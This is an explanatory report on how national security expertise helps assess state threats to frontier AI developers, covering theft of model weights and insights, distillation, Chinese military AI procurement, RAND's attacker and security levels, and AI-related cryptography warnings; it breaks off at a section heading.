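# National security expertise for assessing state threats to AI development

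## What does national security expertise add to the study of threats to AI?

National security expertise adds knowledge of what states can do to the companies and institutes that build AI, what states want from them, and how they usually try to get it. States may try to steal a developer's work, copy it, sabotage it or outpace it. Judging how likely any of this is requires familiarity with intelligence services, military strategy and rival countries' technology, which few computer security specialists or AI researchers have. Most of the public evidence comes from American sources and concerns China, but who counts as an adversary depends on the defender, and a laboratory in Beijing would count the American intelligence services as one.

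An invented case shows where national security expertise is useful. A frontier AI developer, a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, finds that one of its research servers has sent about 40 gigabytes over eleven nights to a rented cloud address that nobody on the team recognises.

A network engineer asks how the data left. The engineer wants to know which account opened the connection, whether an intruder has taken over that account, whether a badly configured backup job would produce the same log, and whether the transfer is still running. These questions come first because the answers can be used to stop the loss.

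An AI researcher asks what the files were, because that determines whether the loss is serious. The largest models take up terabytes, so 40 gigabytes is too little for a complete one, but it is more than enough for the code that trained it and the notes on which experiments failed.

An intelligence analyst investigating an intrusion asks who would want these files and whether that party normally gets its material this way. She also asks about things server logs don't record, such as whether a "recruiter" has recently contacted anyone with access to the machine, or whether other firms have seen the same address. Because watching an intruder can show what he is after, she may even want the connection left open for a few days, which will sound perverse to the engineer.

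All three may be looking at a backup job.

### What there is to take, and how states take it

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The figures are old, but the gap between them explains why theft is appealing, since a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

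Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights leak more easily than model weights. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief with the compute, data and engineers to use a stolen insight can improve every model he trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give him only one working model.

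Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require a break-in. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, describes how it lets an outsider approximate a frontier model through the ordinary customer interface, although doing so at scale still takes substantial compute. Model owners sometimes permit it. In a disclosure that Just Security quotes, OpenAI alleged that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs from American models and had hidden their traffic behind third-party routers. This is OpenAI's account of a commercial rival. If it is right, a network engineer would have seen what looked like a busy customer.

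Intelligence work has its own vocabulary. Human intelligence means obtaining information through people, by recruitment, pressure, deception or conversation. Signals intelligence means obtaining it by intercepting communications and other electronic emissions. Counterintelligence means detecting and thwarting such work by foreign intelligence services. An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether or not a state directs that person. Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an operation. A rented cloud address is weak evidence for attribution because anyone can rent one.

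Analysts also judge capability (what an actor is able to do) separately from intent (what it wants or has decided to do). RAND combined the two when it asked experts how feasible various attacks were. It defined success as requiring a weakness in the target and an attacker both able to exploit it and willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. That definition suits a planner choosing defences, but a low score can mean either that attackers are unable to act or that they are unwilling to. The difference matters because building a capability can take years, whereas a government may change its mind about risk in the first week of a crisis.

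### Five bodies of knowledge

National security experts know how intelligence services pick targets, recruit people and combine different routes of attack. They can tell whether the 40 gigabytes were the whole operation or part of a larger one that also involves, say, a contractor who joined last spring. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Human routes matter even more for algorithmic insights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated these routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

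State cyber operations are a distinct field of expertise. After an engineer closes the hole she found, an intruder may still have access by another route. Judging whether a state intruder does takes knowledge of how patient, well-funded operators work, and habits learned from dealing with criminals can mislead. Security teams often gauge an attack by its price, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. RAND objects that a state that already owns the tool pays little to use it again. RAND also bases its five-step scales of attackers and defences on the difference between state operators and ordinary criminals.

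Knowledge of military strategy and doctrine also helps analysts judge a state's purpose. A state with hidden access to a training cluster might copy from it for years, or save the access for a confrontation and wreck the cluster then. The technical traces can look the same until the attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) found that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations because three characteristics kept most of them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change all three, though unequally. Someone who knows only what malicious software can do is likely to overestimate how much governments have achieved with it.

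Judging what the stolen files would be worth to the recipient requires knowledge of the AI industry and its supply chain: who has advanced chips, who can rent them, who employs people able to run a large training effort, and how soon a given technique will become common knowledge anyway. Without this background, an analyst who sees a rival's model improve six months after the transfer will attribute the improvement to the theft. Toner (2026) warned against that inference in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. She described American companies as exposed to intrusions, insiders and distillation, but she also called Chinese scientists and engineers genuinely innovative and thought it a mistake to make policy as if their advances rested on theft alone.

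The remaining body of knowledge is analytic judgement under uncertainty: setting rival explanations side by side, putting a probability on each and saying what would change it. Its question is how much confidence the whole story deserves. An expert on Chinese intelligence can supply excellent reasons to suspect a Chinese service, and an expert on Russian intelligence can do the same for a Russian one. Neither kind of learning includes a method for weighing those reasons against the backup job. (How well the methods that analysts use for this perform is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

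RAND's interviews with 32 experts suggest where ordinary security knowledge is insufficient. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, such as those using stolen passwords or unpatched software, but their answers varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and the interception of stray signals. They also disagreed far more about capable states, the attackers that worry governments most, than about weaker attackers. Secrecy may explain part of the disagreement, since those who know most may be least free to speak, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

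AI developers have started hiring people with national security expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. This hiring suggests that the companies fear espionage, but it is only indirect evidence of the threat they face. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI security* lists knowledge of nation-state capabilities and strategies among the especially valuable skills, and describes people who combine security skills with AI expertise as relatively rare, even inside frontier companies.

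### Why the public record misleads

The developer in the invented case might reasonably look for precedents to estimate how often states have stolen weights or training code. In 2024, RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, arguably two. The press reports it cited were about Meta and Mistral models that had leaked onto the internet, not state operations. This does not show that state theft is rare.

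An operation enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody decides to publish, and most readers learn of it only if a journalist covers it. Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, give the example of The Mask, an advanced hacking group that the Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed in February 2014. The group had been active since at least 2007, and even its exposure made few headlines. By contrast, over 2,000 news stories followed Kaspersky's report on the attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics. Their statistical analysis found significantly more coverage of operations that used zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor at the time of the attack. They had also expected significantly more coverage of operations attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, but did not find it.

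Much of the selection happens before journalists are involved. According to *A tale of two cybers*, a study of commercial security firms' reporting, these firms investigate only some threats and publish on only some of those, favouring high-profile victims. Most of the firms that publish are Western, so readers learn more about the threats those firms look for than about what Western intelligence services do.

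The most direct evidence on undisclosed attacks comes from Oppenheimer (2024), *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, which measured the delay between attacks by or against the Five Eyes governments (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and their disclosure. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state, and on whether the attack targeted the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Oppenheimer reasoned that attacks nobody has reported yet probably resemble those that took longest to surface, which would make them least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to be attacks on availability, such as knocking a service offline. A state secretly copying model weights fits neither description. The inference cannot be tested directly, but it is hard to think of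 a reason why the best-hidden operations would resemble the conspicuous ones.

The strength of a clean public record as evidence that no thefts occurred depends on how often thefts become public. If each theft has an independent chance *d* of becoming public within some period, the probability that *n* thefts all stay hidden is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 0.9, which might suit attacks that involve a ransom note, three thefts would all stay hidden one time in a thousand, so a clean record would nearly rule out three thefts. If *d* is 0.2, they would all stay hidden about half the time. Both values are invented, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows *d* for state theft from AI developers, and some people inside may not know it either.

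Public reports can give researchers a misleading picture of state cyber activity. Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) described a dataset that the political scientist Brandon Valeriano had compiled from media reports. It contained 106 incidents among 20 rival states, mostly of low intensity, which suggested that talk of cyberwar was overblown. Valeriano acknowledged that public incidents might not represent the whole. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An operation is not the same as an incident between rivals, but the American total for that year was still more than double the number of incidents in the whole dataset. Oppenheimer concludes that there is significant doubt whether researchers have measured restraint at all.

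### Threats that outsiders cannot refute

The argument that the worst operations leave no public trace is flawed because it can support any claim. One result is what political scientists call threat inflation. Technology Liberation Front's *Threat Inflation in Cybersecurity Policy* (2011) repeats Thrall and Cramer's definition of it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Legislators, contractors, journalists, intelligence officials and AI developers can each have their own motives for it. An AI developer that accuses a foreign competitor of theft, for example, may gain from the restrictions that follow.

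In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) accepted that cybersecurity risks were real but found no publicly verifiable evidence for the near-existential dangers that some officials described. They compared the mood with the portrayal of Iraq before the 2003 invasion and with the "bomber gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range bombers. An immediate response on Princeton's CITP Blog, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, agreed that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions. State intrusions have since become far better documented, which weakens the argument that the danger was exaggerated but not the objection to claims the public cannot verify.

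Secrecy also makes claims more persuasive than they should be. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments in which people gave more weight to information about foreign policy when it was labeled secret. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that subjects rated otherwise identical information as more accurate and reliable if they believed it was secret. So an official who says that classified information shows a worse threat may be right, but the claim gains credibility from its secrecy even though nobody can check it.

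A Financial Times story from late 2026 shows how to evaluate such a claim. The newspaper reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the middle of RAND's scale of protection, too low to stop a capable state. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. On its own, the rating is weak evidence. But Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, gave much the same verdict under her own name. Gupta also reports that Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its protections would not suffice against nation-state hackers using advanced methods. That admission is better evidence than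 an anonymous rating because it goes against the company's own interest, but it does not show whether any state has decided to exploit the weakness. Rosen's proposed remedy includes giving the companies access to classified threat assessments, which would help them but leave the public no better informed.

In the case of the developer with the missing 40 gigabytes, the lack of a trace should count as evidence of a hidden state operation only if someone can explain why there would be no trace and what should turn up later if the suspicion is correct. An operation aimed at training code might be followed by further attempts on the same team, an approach to one of its engineers, or an unusual design choice in a competitor's next model. If none of these appears within a year, the analyst should lower her estimate of the likelihood of a state operation, though not to zero, and someone should check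 the backup job again.

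## What do states want from AI, and how can outsiders tell?

Governments seldom say what they want from a foreign AI developer. Analysts infer it from what a government writes for its own officials and soldiers, what it pays for, whom it puts in charge and what its forces practise. Each kind of evidence has gaps, since some plans are never funded and published plans leave out some of the work that ministries fund. Analysts therefore give most weight to an aim that appears in several kinds of evidence.

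| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Military doctrine | How officers learn to picture the next war | Whether their forces could fight it that way |
| Laws | What the state may demand of companies and citizens | How often it does so, and who refuses |
| Budgets | Which priorities survive once they cost money | Secret funds, and spending by provinces or companies |
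| Procurement notices | Particular wants, with prices, dates and suppliers | Classified purchases, and whether the product worked |
| Reorganisations | Which tasks leaders have raised or lowered in rank | The motive, since a purge can look like a reform |
| Exercises and parades | What units rehearse and which equipment exists | How either would fare against an enemy |

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 military parade in Beijing built around unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Beijing stages parades partly for foreign viewers, so the hardware alone could have been for show. But the army has also published thousands of requests to suppliers for military AI, which makes that less likely, because an army has little reason to ask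 suppliers for things it does not want.

### China's plans for its army and economy

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three steps. Mechanisation brings in machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI and other emerging technologies. An "intelligentized" army would gather vast amounts of data and use AI to decide faster and strike more precisely. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), connects this aim with two People's Liberation Army (PLA) concepts. System destruction warfare means paralysing an enemy by striking the nodes that link its forces, such as sensors, communications and command posts. Multi-domain precision warfare means using AI to help find and hit those weak points. Part of this account comes from the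 Pentagon, which has its own reasons to take Chinese doctrine seriously, but the PLA's requests to suppliers fit it well.

Chinese specialists sound less confident than official doctrine. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. The writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the US military, but many worried that the PLA remained behind in developing and fielding it. The articles are several years old, and engineers seeking funding have a reason to say the PLA is behind. Still, fear of lagging is a plausible motive for collecting foreign technology, and it rarely appears in official targets. Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* lists those targets as a modernised army by 2035 and "world-class" forces by 2049.

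China's traditional defence companies have struggled to supply such technology, so the army looks to civilian ones. As McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of civil-military integration encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central, aims instead to bring civilian technology and competition into the defence sector. American officials often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese companies in general. Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople reply that combining civilian and military resources is normal international practice, and that the United States does it too. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, for reasons that McFaul and colleagues call unclear. Its goals for the defence sector have stayed the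 same, so counting mentions of the phrase would wrongly suggest that it had retreated from the policy.

In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee issued recommendations for the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The committee called for using AI across industry, research, public services and government, under the label "AI Plus", and for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. It also repeated the army's three-step formula. Five-year plans deserve more weight than most official language because ministries and provinces turn them into targets and budgets. But officials can relabel old projects as "AI Plus", so counting those projects would probably overstate the change.

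### Who collects foreign technology

Several Chinese bodies collect foreign technology in different ways. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, runs human sources and hacking operations, often through provincial bureaus, and the armed forces run their own. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has lawfully gathered foreign research from journals, patents and other open sources since the 1950s. Ministries and local governments recruit researchers trained abroad. An AI developer may therefore face hacking, job offers to its staff or close study of its published papers, not necessarily all directed by one office. Beijing denies stealing technology and says it is a major victim of hacking.

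In April 2024 China broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had included the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units for about eight years. It placed a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, the top military body. The change suggests leaders wanted closer control of those units. But it came amid corruption investigations of senior officers, and outsiders cannot tell how much it was motivated by distrust rather than strategy.

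It is easy to read too much into Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and foreign commentators often quote it alone. Chinese officials reply that the law also requires the intelligence services, in article 8, to respect human rights and protect lawful interests. A Chinese company would probably still find it hard to use article 8 to refuse a request. Neither article shows how often the services make such requests, or whether they have ever made one about a foreign AI model.

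### What the Chinese army buys

Outsiders can learn more from published contracts. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, checked a subset by hand, then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties took eleven of the top fifteen places, but 243 of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. These newcomers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes. Their contracts were smaller, averaging about $170,000 compared with $747,000 for the state-owned companies.

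Some notices from early 2023 are missing, but the number from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent (not the 16 percent printed in the study). The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, roughly a thousandth of Chinese military spending by the estimates that McFaul and colleagues cite.

McFaul and colleagues' category of newcomers depends on what companies disclose about themselves, and they accept that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, the most successful newcomer with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were behind its new owners. The figures on competition may also be misleading. All three groups won 61 to 63 percent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, but each notice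 lists only the three most competitive bids. If small companies finish fourth or worse more often than state-owned ones, the figures leave out more of their losses.

Requests for proposals, which the PLA publishes before it awards a contract, reveal more about what it wants AI for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to support commanders' decisions, tools for finding American ships and submarines, ways to interfere with satellite signals, and systems for making and detecting deepfakes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests trial purchases. A request proves that some office wanted a product and expected to pay for it, but not, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, that the product arrived or worked. The documents have since gone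 offline and the study does not cite them individually, so readers who want to check them have to ask the researchers for copies.

Growth over a longer period is harder to establish. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI contracts among 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The later total of 2,857 covers two years and comes from a different search, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

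The most useful finding for a foreign AI developer is that the PLA gets much of its AI from companies that may also sell to civilians. A technique that leaks into the Chinese software industry could therefore reach the PLA even if no officer ordered a theft.

### Is Beijing racing for human-level AI?

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are racing to build human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or mainly want to spread existing AI through the economy and the military. The threat depends on which is true, because a government racing to build AGI would highly value unpublished research from the leading laboratories and might accept serious diplomatic trouble to get it. If the main goal is to spread AI, a government can do a great deal with models slightly behind the best, which its own companies can supply.

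Chinese public statements are ambiguous evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render the phrase as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include current chatbots. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond it, at superintelligence. Both executives speak for their companies, however, and may want to attract investors and recruits, as American founders do. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the prospect of a race seriously enough to recommend in November 2024 that the United States start an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

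The case that China is focused on spreading AI use, rather than racing to human-level AI, rests on published targets and contracts. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet set a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan set no date for human-level AI. The army's many small contracts for translation, data processing and drone control also suggest a focus on spreading AI use. Targets and contracts are better evidence than speeches because they commit particular offices to deadlines and spending. They are weakest as evidence about a secret race, since a state laboratory training a very large model is unlikely to advertise for suppliers on a public website.

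Judging by the public record, government policy looks more like an effort to spread AI through the economy than a race to build the most advanced systems, which is the ambition of some companies. A government that cares mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals may still protect and subsidise a few laboratories in case their founders are right to race.

Evidence helps distinguish the two readings only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Purchases of advanced chips fail this test because both aims require chips. Better signs of a state-led race would be an order pooling several companies' chips in one laboratory, or a ban on publishing the weights of strong models. As an example with invented figures, if an analyst starts with odds of one to three in favour of a race and thinks a ban is four times as likely if the race is real, a ban would raise her odds to four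 to three. Continued open publication would lower her odds, but by less, because a government in a race might still let companies win users by giving models away.

### Common misreadings

Analysts often make an error called mirror-imaging, which is assuming that a rival thinks as they do. Americans who hear their own laboratories discuss AGI every week may assume that the Politburo does too. The PLA's interest in decision-support software is a subtler case. Many armies want such software to help commanders cope with too much information, but Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA also wants it because it doesn't trust its own officers' decisions. An analyst from an army that takes pride in its junior officers might not consider that motive.

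Outsiders can also mistake slogans for plans. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and people have since quoted him as though he had announced a programme. A slogan becomes useful evidence once a government attaches an office, money and a deadline to it.

Translated extracts can mislead. "Intelligentized" sounds ominous in English, but the Chinese word, *zhinenghua*, also appears in advertisements for household appliances. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate their documents, then went back to the Chinese text for the ones they analysed. Readers who cannot check the original should at least find out what came before and after the quoted sentence, who wrote it, and whether the writer speaks for anyone else. A colonel's journal article, for example, may argue for a position that was later rejected.

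### The United States and other states

An analyst in Beijing can ask the same questions about the United States, whose published strategy includes the National Security Strategy of December 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *2025* (2025), the strategy from Donald Trump's first term described China and Russia as challenging American power, whereas the new one treats China chiefly as an economic competitor and does not name Russia as a threat. This change does not show that American agencies have stopped spying on either country.

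A foreign analyst studying the United States could point to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the US government can compel American communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. She could also point to the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2025. She might well call this military-civil fusion, but she would then be underrating the ability of American companies to fight their government in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone.

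Russia has had a national AI strategy since 2019, but its war in Ukraine is a better guide to what it wants now, such as drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals. Russia has few advanced chips, so it could probably make less use of stolen model weights than China. It might benefit more from access to a developer's customers or a way to disrupt the developer, though this is inferred from Russia's means and no published Russian document confirms it.

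The best public evidence on Iran and North Korea comes from how their hackers use commercial AI models. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it had identified. Their uses included researching defence organisations and writing material for influence campaigns. North Korean groups asked about cryptocurrency and drafted job applications, which fits a government short of foreign money. The report covers only the users that one company managed to identify, and both governments routinely deny hacking. This evidence suggests that the two states want working tools more than the means to build a frontier model.

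Britain, an American ally, is similarly curious about frontier models and has easier access to them. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers, sometimes before release, which gives the government early warning of what the models can do. The government can also compel companies to cooperate. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users keep in its cloud. The government would neither confirm nor deny the order.

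### What a state would take from a developer

The most valuable thing to steal depends on what the thief can already do. Weights suit a state that has chips but no model as good, and algorithmic insights suit one with strong laboratories of its own, above all China. Access to customers would appeal to almost any intelligence service, because people paste contracts, source code and draft policies into AI systems. Early warning means learning before others what the next model can do, and a few internal test results may be enough. (A state might also prefer to damage the work, which is a different calculation.)

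On 2 December 2026, three American government bodies issued a joint statement about encryption that showed how valuable early warning could be. They were the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In the text NSA published, they said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In their current assessment, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This wording rules out a danger that is both immediate and widespread, but not a narrow danger today or a widespread one in several years.

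In a separate and more urgent release, NSA called the discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

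Outsiders cannot yet judge the size of the discovery. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites a US official who said it was different from the theoretical finding Anthropic had published that week. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST, the agency in charge of civilian encryption standards, also named no algorithms in its 3 December statement. His understanding is that those who know the details have sworn secrecy. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), security executive Keenan Skelly observed that NSA was recommending the same algorithms as before on a faster timetable.

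Some informed parties have nevertheless committed to expensive changes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that endorsed the government's guidance, moved its deadline for the new encryption from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the decision to "new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The earlier deadline is stronger evidence than a statement of concern, though Cloudflare also sells security services and may benefit from appearing to act quickly.

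A state can have reason to steal encrypted data years before it can read it. The NSA warned that adversaries already store encrypted material in the hope of reading it later, and CBS News notes that American intelligence agencies do the same. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality, *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the change to new encryption takes, and *z* is how many years remain until the old encryption can be broken. Whenever the inequality holds, some secrets will come out too early. If *x* is 15, *y* is 5 and *z* is 12, an eavesdropper can read messages sent just before the change for the last 8 years of their intended secrecy. An intelligence service that steals a better code-breaking method from an AI developer shortens *z*, and if nobody notices the theft, *z* is shorter only for that service.

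Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for AI to stress-test encryption. The request probably refers to MISTY1, a cipher the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013, and they took it as a sign that the army might want to read old collections of encrypted material as well as current traffic. But testing ciphers is also ordinary defensive work, and one request is not enough to show which purpose the army had.

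NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and the companies' disclosure gave it knowledge that a Chinese or Russian service would have to steal. The disclosure also gave such a service more targets, because several companies and agencies now hold at least part of the secret. Prince in effect identified Cloudflare as one of those companies by citing new information in public. A method for breaking a cipher may fill only a few pages of notes and code, and 40 gigabytes, the amount that left the invented developer's server, would hold it many times over.

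## What can a state attacker do that a criminal cannot?

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each definition sets rough upper limits on the operation's people, time and money, and describes what the attackers have before they start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
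|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience of security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but little else |
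| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the very best of them | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, with infrastructure and access built over decades |

The maximum budget rises a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, but a standard state operation (OC4) has no more money per person than a good criminal one (OC3). An OC3 gang of ten and an OC4 team of a hundred both have $100,000 per member. The state team's advantages are more people, a wider range of professions, and infrastructure that earlier budgets have already paid for. At OC5, the budget per person rises to $1 million.

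The OC classes describe operations rather than attackers. A skilled gang counts as OC2 when it sprays attacks at random, and a leading state runs operations of very different sizes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A hundred operations at the OC4 ceiling would cost $1 billion, as much as a single one at the OC5 ceiling. For comparison, the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. An analyst who asks whether a particular state could steal from a developer therefore also has to ask how highly that state would prioritize the developer among its targets.

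### The matching security levels

RAND defines five security levels, one for each class of attack. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional opportunists. SL3 should hold against crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against most standard operations by leading institutions. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

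Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since written a preliminary standard for defending against OC5 attackers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They describe their scheme for vetting staff as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether any private vetting would be enough. A company can't check candidates against an intelligence service's files.

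### How RAND scored the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study (31, according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from these interviews and the published literature, where a vector is a distinct method that brings a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, four of which cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND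 included a vector if it found a successful real-world use. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, or that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An operation counts as a success if it makes progress towards the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. A high score for OC4 therefore doesn't mean that a state can steal a well-guarded model.

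Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. Those eight are the most direct answer to what a state can do that a criminal cannot. A gang or an insider could, at least in principle, use any of the other 30 that work at all, so most of a state's advantage must come from using the same kinds of methods with more skill, on a larger scale and for longer.

States also have good reasons to use simple methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. A state operator who finds an exposed password can keep secret tools for later, and the intrusion will look like something anyone could have done. An analyst can therefore infer only an attacker's minimum capability from how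 sophisticated an attack looks. In the invented case of the missing 40 gigabytes, an OC2 hacker could manage a slow transfer to a rented address, but that doesn't rule out an OC5 operation.

The experts' views of capable states differed especially widely on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from by-products of computing such as a machine's power use or stray radio signals, and on ready access to large numbers of zero-days. They disagreed even more about defence. Some experts thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, most of the money spent above SL3 is wasted, and if the second is right, most of the money spent on SL5 is wasted too, at least as protection against OC5 attackers.

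Professional background seems to explain some of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but they may also be used to working in places where nobody questioned the cost of such measures.

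### What a state can draw on

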